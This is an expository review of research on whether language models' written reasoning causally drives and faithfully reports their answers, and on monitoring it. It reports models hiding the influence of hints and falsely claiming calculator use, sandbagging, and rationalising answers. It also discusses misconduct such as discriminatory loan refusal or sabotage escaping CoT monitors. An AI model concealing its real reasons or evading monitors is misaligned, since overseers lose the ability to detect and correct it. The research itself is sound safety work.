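Forced answering can miss an important sentence because it measures only the answer available at that moment. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model continue instead. They generated 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, then compared the final answers. Many continuations from before the sentence will contain something very similar to it, so they kept only those that replaced it with a sentence of different meaning. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

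Σ *P*(*a*) ln [*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers *a*, *P* is the distribution of final answers with a different sentence and *Q* is the distribution with the original one. If 40% of continuations reach the right answer with a different sentence and 90% reach it with the original, the importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If the sentence makes no difference, it is 0.

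In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It noted that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits and was heading towards an answer of 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually gave it 419,430 and the correct answer, 19. The chance of a correct final answer rose sharply at sentence 13, but forced answering didn't detect this because the model had only chosen a method and hadn't yet done the calculation.

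The two measures also gave different results across the whole sample. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, but sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effect when the model could continue. Once a model has chosen a method, the calculation may follow almost automatically, so replacing one line of it changes little.

Bogdan and colleagues found partial support inside the network. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often plans and checks. The sentences that received most of this attention also tended to affect later text more, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22. The main analysis used 20 chains from one 14-billion-parameter model, on problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The findings may not apply to easy decisions, where almost every continuation ends the same way.

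For the refused loan, an auditor could use when the model settled on refusing to choose what to test next. If the model would have refused before writing anything, its written reasoning is unlikely to have produced the refusal. The auditor should then change facts in the prompt, such as the debt ratio or the neighbourhood, to see which of them matter, because the timing alone can't show this. If the refusal became likely only at the twelfth sentence, the auditor should resample the reasoning from just before that sentence. Even if the sentence turns out to be influential, it may not be the original cause, because the neighbourhood could have led the model to write it.

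Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each sentence would take about 14,400 runs for one decision. Forced answering needs only one short run per sentence, so an auditor could use it to narrow the search, at the risk of missing a sentence like the thirteenth. Both methods require the raw chain and a way to make the model continue from an edited version of it. Developers that release only summaries don't provide these.

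An auditor can test whether the later checks matter by planting a false statement, such as a wrong debt ratio, partway through the chain and seeing how often the model corrects it before deciding. This is more direct than relying on whether the answer stays stable, which isn't enough to tell whether the checks matter.

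## Does the written reasoning report what produced the answer?

A sentence in a chain of thought can affect the answer and still misstate the reason for it. To check whether the chain mentions a real cause, researchers need to know at least one cause in advance, and the easiest way is to add one themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches from C to A, the hint presumably caused the switch. A judge, usually another language model, then checks whether the chain mentions the hint.

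Failing this test shows that the chain left out a cause, since it never mentions a hint that changed the answer. Passing is less informative, because a chain that mentions the hint may still misdescribe its role, for example by presenting it as a check on an answer the model had already worked out. As in the loan experiments, the model chooses tokens partly at random, so the test is better for measuring rates than for judging single answers.

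### How often models mention a hint

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version of this test in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, neither of which was a reasoning model. In one condition, the right option was always in the same position, such as B, and the models learned to favour that position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and that the chains argued for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. According to a forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this design roughly holds the chain constant while the bias varies. The result therefore rules out the simple account in which the question produces the chain and the chain alone produces the answer.

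Reasoning models do better on this test, though not consistently. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with an ordinary DeepSeek model. Later that year, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint on R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated that design with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. The table gives the share of hint-influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint:

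| Study | Model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek, ordinary model | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

R1's two scores are quite different, so these rates depend on the hints and the judge as well as on the model. In Young's data, models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Three ways of judging the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also cites a study in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints more often because they conflict with its own working.

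Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in what they show the user. These percentages don't establish that, because a final answer is shorter and has a different purpose, and a keyword search can't distinguish a passing mention from an admission of influence. The gap still matters, since a loan applicant normally sees only the final answer.

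In Anthropic's study, the researchers also trained models in settings where following a hint earned reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the researchers concluded that reading the chain can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

The newest large test moves the cue out of the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative politics. The cue was either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, and it was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. They counted how often a chain recorded a *decision* to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard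 than mentioning the cue. Their main measure is

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose chain records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those chains record the decision, unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The difference between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the gap in unverbalised adoption by at most 7 points. A loan model in actual use would probably read an applicant's details from the bank's files, through a tool and in raw form. Every model recorded its decisions least often under those conditions, although these cues concerned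 a user's preferences, not facts about an applicant.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chains mislead on ordinary questions. It gave 15 models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. One pair compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered No in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the paper's example it reasoned from the hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

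Each argument looks passable alone, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general bias towards Yes or No on questions of that type. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini gave unfaithful answers on 13.49%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs).

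These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the hint tests, which look far worse. Young's percentages cover only answers that a hint had changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues' percentages cover every pair, including those where the model had no bias to report. Arcuschin and colleagues' results therefore show that this kind of contradiction is rare in the better models, but they don't measure how often a model discloses a bias when it has one.

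The cause is also less certain than in a hint test. Reversing a question might change which facts a model recalls, so the model might honestly reach a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is likelier, partly because models sometimes altered a fact, such as a film's release date, in just the way that kept the answer the same. Probes could also partly detect the bias before the reasoning began, though these are weak evidence about when a model decides.

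### Claude 3.5 Haiku from the inside

In all these tests, researchers infer causes from behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes cases in which researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's text with attribution graphs of its computation.

In the simplest case, the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another group computed the last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately, by predicting text.

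In this case, the model explained its answer after giving it, so the explanation wasn't a chain of thought. If the model had written out the carrying first, those digits would have become part of its input, and it might well have used them. People often cite the case against chains of thought, but it is better evidence against trusting a model's later account of how it reached a decision.

Three other cases do involve reasoning written before an answer:

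| Task | What the model wrote | What the graph suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | Steps that use the square root of 64 | It computed that square root |
| Find the cosine of 23,423 | A value, supposedly from a calculator | It guessed |
| Find the same cosine, multiply it by 5, and compare with a user's answer of 4 | A cosine of 0.8, leading to 4 | It divided 4 by 5 to get the cosine |

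The researchers tested the first and third accounts by changing the answer that the user suggested. In the square-root problem, the model still computed the root of 64 correctly. In the cosine problem, its reasoning led to whatever answer the user had suggested. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 also made the model less likely to write 0.8. The evidence is weaker in the calculator case. The model's claim to have used a calculator was false, because it had none. The graph shows no calculation, but it captures only part of the model's computation, so one could still have taken place.

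In the third case, the written 0.8 may have led to the answer, because 0.8 × 5 is 4. An auditor who changed that number and saw the answer change would correctly conclude that the step mattered. But the model got the 0.8 from the user's answer, which the chain then presented as a result. Testing whether the text affects the answer therefore doesn't show whether the text reports where the answer came from.

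Anthropic estimates that understanding such a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers had also picked prompts where they already suspected what was wrong, and the graph did not show why the model attended to the user's answer. Such graphs may not explain a model completely, but these cases show that faithful and unfaithful chains of thought can look equally convincing.

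### Many routes and one line of text

Barez and colleagues suggest that such mismatches arise because a transformer processes information in many components at once, while text is a single sequence. In Llama-2 7B, for example, several attention heads took the same answer from different places. A short chain can describe at most one or two such routes. The routes may also be redundant. If a model can both recall that 12 × 12 is 144 and calculate the square root of 144, deleting a written step about 12 × 12 may not change the answer.

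This explains well why chains leave things out, but not why a model would invent a calculator. It also can't explain why models with broadly similar designs acknowledged hints at rates from 40% to 90% in Young's results. Training probably accounts for much of that range. Chua and Evans found some evidence that training with reward models, which score how good a response looks, makes chains less faithful.

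Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation. They say a faithful explanation must reason soundly, cite considerations that affect the answer, and include all the relevant causes. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint that influenced the answer fails the third requirement. As an example of failing the first, they describe a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and then silently uses the correct value, 13, so anyone who followed its written steps would get a different answer.

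"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" also estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated the text as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. It recommends continuing to use the text to communicate, but not treating it as an explanation without testing its causal role. The evidence supports this recommendation, but not the stronger view, which people sometimes take from the same results, that the text is worthless as evidence.

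*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any readable text has to compress the computation, and leaving out a hint may be part of that compression. In some settings, a larger token budget raised the rate at which models mentioned hints to as much as 90%. This is a fair defence against the charge that chains are fabricated, but compression could still leave out a factor that matters, such as the influence of an applicant's neighbourhood on a loan decision.

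### When the work has to be on the page

The main reply to the sceptics, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), asks instead whether the text holds enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, even if it isn't a complete record. METR suggests thinking of the chain more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as an account of the model's own thinking. Someone's scratch paper may not show why they took up a problem, but it will show the long division they needed to solve it.

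Korbak and colleagues separate two reasons why misconduct might appear in the text. One is propensity: models tend to write down what they're doing even if they don't have to. The other is necessity, which gives a stronger argument:

1. Because of the depth limit, a sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens.
2. Models learned language from people and mostly use words in their ordinary senses, so people can usually read those tokens.
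3. Many of the most serious kinds of misconduct, such as planning a sabotage while avoiding detection, probably need long reasoning.
4. A model that attempts them should therefore leave readable traces.

The hint tests don't refute this, because they examine the written reasoning where the model needs it least. A model can follow the remark "the answer is A" without writing a word about it. Suppose instead the hint gave the answer only as the result of a forty-step calculation. A model that couldn't do forty steps in its activations would have to write some of them down before it could use the hint. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) showed that the chain becomes a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise summarises the research as finding that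 reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

Each premise has a weak point, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge most of them. The depth limit guarantees that *some* of the reasoning appears, but the incriminating part might be short enough to stay in the activations. Models could stop using words in their ordinary senses, especially if training rewards only final answers. Some harmful acts need hardly any reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust models with important tasks. For example, a model can weigh an applicant's neighbourhood in a single pass, so it could refuse a loan on discriminatory grounds without needing to write out its reasoning. An auditor would have to rely on the model's propensity to write it out anyway, which the hint tests measure with mixed results.

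### Scoring what a monitor can catch

Researchers can directly measure how well a monitor catches misconduct by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Intervention evaluations add something, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the chain that it affected the answer. Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict whether the model did something that experimenters can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

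None of these requires a complete account of the computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Strictly speaking, its chain of thought is unfaithful, but the omission doesn't hinder a monitor that also knows this fact.

As Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, put it, the score is simply

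score = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves properly in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs, its true positive rate is 0.8. If it wrongly flags 10 of the others, its true negative rate is 0.9, and its score is the product of the two rates, 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25.

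A monitor with a respectable score can still raise many false alarms. If 100 of a bank's 10,000 loan decisions were improper, the same monitor would flag 80 of them along with 990 proper ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Those flags might be good enough for choosing which files a person should reread, but they would be useless as findings against the bank.

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that reading the chain worked much better than watching only actions and outputs. Longer chains were easier to monitor. In two large reinforcement-learning runs, training didn't noticeably damage monitorability, though OpenAI doesn't rule out damage at larger scales. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could also match a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, but this took more computation. Monitorability was very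 low, however, on a test of whether models disclose that they are going along with a user's view, which fits the poor rates for opinion hints.

Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint, improved the results further. Most of the gain came from the new chain of thought the model wrote before replying. The replies alone helped less, which again suggests that an auditor should not rely on a model's answers about itself.

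Intervention scores also measure rates, not single answers. If a hint raises the share of B answers from 30% to 60%, at least half of the B answers given with the hint are due to it. OpenAI's measure gives the monitor full credit for true positives if the monitor flags at least half of those B answers, whichever ones they are. A high score therefore means that the monitor gets the rate roughly right, not that it can identify which answers the hint changed.

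Random variation can also distort these scores. Guan and colleagues tested a monitor on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Late in the training run, the model largely stopped sandbagging, which left the monitor little to detect, so monitorability appeared to collapse. The researchers now use some of the samples to choose the questions on which the intervention has a clear effect, and score the monitor on the remaining samples. With that change, the late part of the run no longer had enough valid questions to report a score.

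Xiong and colleagues tracked two small models through reinforcement learning and found that harder test tasks had lower monitorability scores. This seems to count against the necessity argument, but it probably limits how far the argument generalises rather than refuting it, because the argument requires the misconduct itself to be difficult. A harder question doesn't make a hint harder to use and, if anything, gives the model more reason to copy it, which takes no written steps. They also found no reliable link between a model's ability and its monitorability, so auditors can't assume that a better model is easier to read.

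Such scores may not last. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that researchers can train models to write more informative chains. It remains unclear how well this improvement survives further training. The paper also reports that recent gains in reasoning without written steps cast doubt on the whole approach.

### What an auditor can still use the text for

The text remains useful for detecting some kinds of misconduct. Korbak and colleagues note that misbehaving models have often written things like "Let's hack", and such a sentence is a good reason to investigate. A chain with nothing suspicious in it doesn't show that the model behaved well, since the model may be able to misbehave without writing anything down. If a bank searched its loan model's chains for mentions of a neighbourhood, every hit would be informative, but a low number of hits wouldn't prove that its lending was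 fair.

Investigators can also use chains to reconstruct some incidents. Korbak and colleagues also quote the sentence "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to." An investigator can check that stated cause by looking at what the website contained and running the model again without that content. Reconstruction works best for long tasks in which the model had to write down its plans and results to keep track of them, and in which investigators can use logs of its actions to confirm the account. Even then, a plausible intermediate step may have come from something other than the written reasoning, as in the example of the cosine of 0.8.

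An auditor can't establish the reason for an individual decision from the written reasoning alone. If the loan model refuses an application and its chain of thought discusses only the debt ratio, the refusal may have depended on the debt ratio or on the neighbourhood, or either might have been enough alone. The text would look the same in each case. To distinguish them, the auditor has to change the facts in the application or the activations inside the model, and check whether the model still refuses.

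## Can internal signals make long reasoning more reliable?

An auditor explaining a single loan refusal has to find its cause, but a developer often needs only a warning that a step has gone wrong, early enough for the model to redo it. A wrong step can sound as plausible as a correct one, so researchers have looked for signs of error in activations and attribution graphs. Such signs would be most useful on long tasks, where even rare errors add up.

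### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the result. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For even odds, *s* is 0.5:

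| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer, so a gain that looks trivial on short questions can matter a lot on long tasks. A 50% chance of success is also a lenient standard. To complete 69 steps 99% of the time, a model would need about 99.985% accuracy per step.

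Error rates vary in practice. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step. It got 94.8% of expressions with three operations right, but only 53% of those with ten. If every operation carried the same independent risk of error, it would have got about 84% of the ten-operation expressions right. Longer expressions have more brackets and larger numbers, so the individual steps were probably harder.

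Errors can also cluster, in which case the formula underestimates how often a model succeeds. Suppose a model never errs on half of its problems and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 69 steps without an error 62% of the time instead of 50%.

Many errors also don't lead to a wrong answer. The small reasoning model in Zhou, Rong and Lin's experiment usually recovered from a planted error if it could keep reasoning. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps but later corrects half of its errors has a horizon of about 138 steps.

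### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail on long tasks even when the tasks require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the matching numbers. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

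Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as right if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With no errors in the record, accuracy was still below its starting level, which they attributed to the length of the text. It fell further as they added errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They argue that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Length had little effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but earlier errors still lowered their accuracy.

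Qwen3 models in reasoning mode did not have this problem. They were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the record of earlier turns was entirely wrong or correct. Reinforcement learning may have made them less prone to continue a pattern. But the set-up also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each turn afresh. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an error affects later steps within one long chain, where the mistaken text remains part of the input.

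Something similar may happen to agents, which are models that use tools and act over many rounds. Sinha and colleagues reviewed another group's notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that agents had repeated or built on earlier mistakes in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failed runs. These estimates are loose because it is often unclear whether an action was an error.

Written reasoning let models complete much longer tasks. When 2025 models had to add up many numbers in a single response, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. By the end of 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nobody can convert such a task into a number of additions, so the two results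 aren't directly comparable.

### Checking a step by its attribution graph

Zhao and colleagues asked whether a wrong step leaves a recognisable pattern in the computation behind it. Their method has four stages:

1. For every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a transcoder with 131,072 features, of which only 128 can be active at a time. They then put the transcoders in place of the feed-forward blocks.
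2. At the end of each written step, they traced the model's next-token scores back to the features and input tokens that contributed most, which gave them one attribution graph per step.
3. They cut each graph down to the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence and summarised it as a list of numbers. These included how many features were active in each layer, how strong they were, how densely they were connected, and how confident the model was in its next token.
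4. They trained a classifier, made of many small decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the step was right.

To get labelled steps for training, the researchers had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judge each step. In the two artificial tasks, arithmetic and true-or-false logic, a program also checked whether the simplified expression still had the correct value. The researchers kept only the steps on which both checks agreed. They discarded everything after the first error in a chain, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation from a wrong number should count as right.

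The table gives the AUC of each method, where 0.5 is chance. The last column shows the share of correct steps that the graph classifier flags when it is set to catch 95% of the errors.

| Task | Wrong steps | Best method using output probabilities | Best method using activations | Graph classifier | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 37% |
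| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 80% |

The graph classifier did best on all three tasks, but it was compared with weak baselines, none of which read the text. The two trained probes scored between 0.53 and 0.56, and on two of the tasks the linear probe worked best at layer 0, before the network had done any processing. Other researchers have made much better predictions from activations, though mostly about whether a whole answer is right, which is easier to predict than whether a single step is. On arithmetic, the obvious text-based method is to check each step with a calculator, which is more or less how the researchers made their labels.

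The graph's shape mattered least, although Zhao and colleagues describe the pattern as a "structural fingerprint". On arithmetic, false alarms rose from 37% to 39% without the measures of connectivity, and to 49% without the measures of feature strength and influence.

The patterns also carried over poorly from one task to another. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on school mathematics, and one trained on school mathematics scored 0.46 on logic, slightly worse than guessing. One classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and school mathematics, but not on logic. The method can therefore cover several kinds of task, but it needs labelled errors from each.

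Zhao and colleagues also corrected two errors by changing a single feature. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14, ignoring the outer bracket. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7, then multiplied by 7 to get the correct answer, 147. In the other case, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42 because it subtracted 41 from −1. Strengthening a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1 instead.

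These two cases are good evidence that the features affected the errors, but weak evidence that changing features is a reliable way to fix errors. In each case, a person who could see what had gone wrong chose which feature to change and in which direction. The researchers don't report how often such changes fix errors in a larger set, and they didn't test how often the same changes would spoil correct steps. They also say the method takes too much computation to be a practical verifier. They tested it on one ordinary model with short chains, so it is unclear how it would work on a reasoning model that backtracks.

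### Probes for wrong answers

A probe takes far less computation than a graph because it reads activations the model has already computed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided the chains of six reasoning models at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". They used another model to find the intermediate answer in each part and judge whether it was right, then trained a probe to predict that judgement from the last layer's activations at the end of the part. The probe's AUC was mostly above 0.7 and exceeded 0.9 for one 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. Its probabilities were usually well calibrated, meaning that, for example, answers given an 80% chance of being right were right about 80% of the time.

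Transfer was again uneven. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on competition mathematics scored 0.83 on school mathematics but only 0.63 on logic puzzles. On AIME problems it still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76, but its probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues used a probe to stop chains early, which doesn't correct errors but saved 24% of the tokens at almost the same accuracy.

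Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did try to correct errors. Their linear probe predicted whether a finished chain had reached the right answer with an AUC of 0.95 in Qwen2.5-3B, although in four other models tested on new problems it managed only 0.72 to 0.85. When asked, the models gave almost the same confidence for wrong chains as for right ones, 4.55 against 4.87 out of 5. They then used the probe in several ways:

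- Removing the probe's error direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and in the smaller of two models a strong dose lowered it by 6.
- When the 3-billion-parameter model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, picking the one with the best probe score gave 62% accuracy. Taking the most common answer gave 75%, and at least one solution was right for 88% of the problems.
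- Having the model redo every answer cost it 3 points. Redoing only the answers that really were wrong, which requires a perfect detector, gained 1 point.
- Blending in activations from a correct chain in equal measure cut accuracy from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The last experiment is poor evidence for this, because activations from a different chain don't match the surrounding text, and inserting them would probably ruin the output regardless of what they encoded. The results on retrying are more informative. Even perfect error detection barely helped these models, because they tended to repeat the error when they retried. Detection therefore helps only if something can produce a better step.

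A probe may also detect failure without being able to locate it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with hard mathematics problems. They cut each failed chain at regular points, let the model continue from there, typically 8 or 16 times, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Let *V*ₜ be that success rate after step *t*, and let *V*\*ₜ be the highest rate at step *t* or any later point of the chain. The chain is lost at the first step where *V*\*ₜ is 0.1 or less. For example:

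| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V*ₜ | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| *V*\*ₜ | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

This invented chain is lost at step 4. Step 2 looked disastrous, but the model recovered from it.

Only a minority of the failed chains were sound until a single mistake ruined them. More than half were lost at step 0, meaning that the model could hardly ever solve the problem, so they contain no faulty step for a detector to catch. In others, the model could still have reached a correct answer right up to the end, and a new attempt might well have succeeded. The rest were lost partway through, but even in these the success rate just before the fatal step was usually already low.

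The probe separated right chains from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.81. A classifier that used eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78, so the activations added only a little. Even at the end of the chain, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe rated 81% of the chains lost partway as more likely right than wrong. Subhnil and colleagues also tested several probes on finding the step where a chain was lost, and no single probe beat a rule that used only the chain's length to guess a late step. The task is partly unfair to a probe because whether a chain is lost depends on what the model writes next, but a system that repairs errors as they happen would have the same disadvantage.

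Repairs inside the network have worked better on short problems without written steps. Besides back-patching, Pan and colleagues describe a method that edits particular attention modules and another that gives early layers access to the results of later ones. Both improved accuracy on questions that require combining a few facts. Steering a reasoning model to backtrack more is another possible response to an alarm, but it is unclear whether this improves the answers.

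### What false alarms cost

Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, which would be much better than the graph classifier. In 1,000 steps with 10 errors, it produces:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong steps | 9 | 1 |
| 990 correct steps | about 50 | about 940 |

Only about 15% of the flagged steps are actually wrong, because correct steps are much more common than errors. If the model could repair every detected error and leave the falsely flagged steps unharmed, the per-step error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The horizon would grow from 69 steps to 693, but a 1,000-step task would still fail 63% of the time.

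Repairs can also introduce errors. If 2% of the unnecessary repairs make a correct step wrong, the error rate doubles to about 0.2%, and the horizon falls to roughly 350 steps. At 18%, the horizon is back at about 69 steps, and the detector provides no benefit. Every false alarm also takes time, whether a model redoes the step or a person checks it.

Stopping the task at the first alarm would be worse still. False alarms compound over steps as errors do, so a flawless run of 69 steps would have only a 3% chance of avoiding one (0.95⁶⁹ ≈ 0.03).

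Existing detectors are further from being useful. If the graph classifier were set to catch 95% of errors, it would find about 11 of 12 errors in 1,000 arithmetic steps but also flag about 370 correct steps. In 1,000 steps of school mathematics, it would find 63 of 66 errors and flag more than 740 correct steps. With a stricter threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

### Tests on agents

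On agent tasks, researchers have mostly used internal signals to abandon runs that look likely to fail. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in a text-based crafting game of up to 20 rounds and a simulated shopping site of up to 10. After each of the first six rounds, a probe on the model's activations estimated the risk of failure, and the system stopped the run if the estimate was too high. The probes were already informative in the first round, when methods that used only the agent's behaviour were barely better than chance.

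A successful run has to pass every check to finish, so Ruan and colleagues set the thresholds jointly. Two checks that each let through 98% of successful runs will together let through 96% to 98%, depending on whether they stop the same runs. With the thresholds set to let 90% of successful runs finish, the system saved up to 60% of the tokens. A developer could use the saved tokens for new attempts, but the method doesn't correct a failing run. Certifying that at least 99% of successful runs will pass every check requires an independent sample with at least 299 successful runs.

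Such a probe may simply recognise hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but only 0.50 among runs of the same task, because those runs all get the same score.

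Published results usually pool many tasks. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, over 99.9% of the comparisons behind a pooled AUC paired runs of different tasks or runs by different models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, every kind of monitor they tried, including probes on activations, had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run. In their simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only once a monitor's AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Predictions improved later in the run, when stopping would save fewer tokens.

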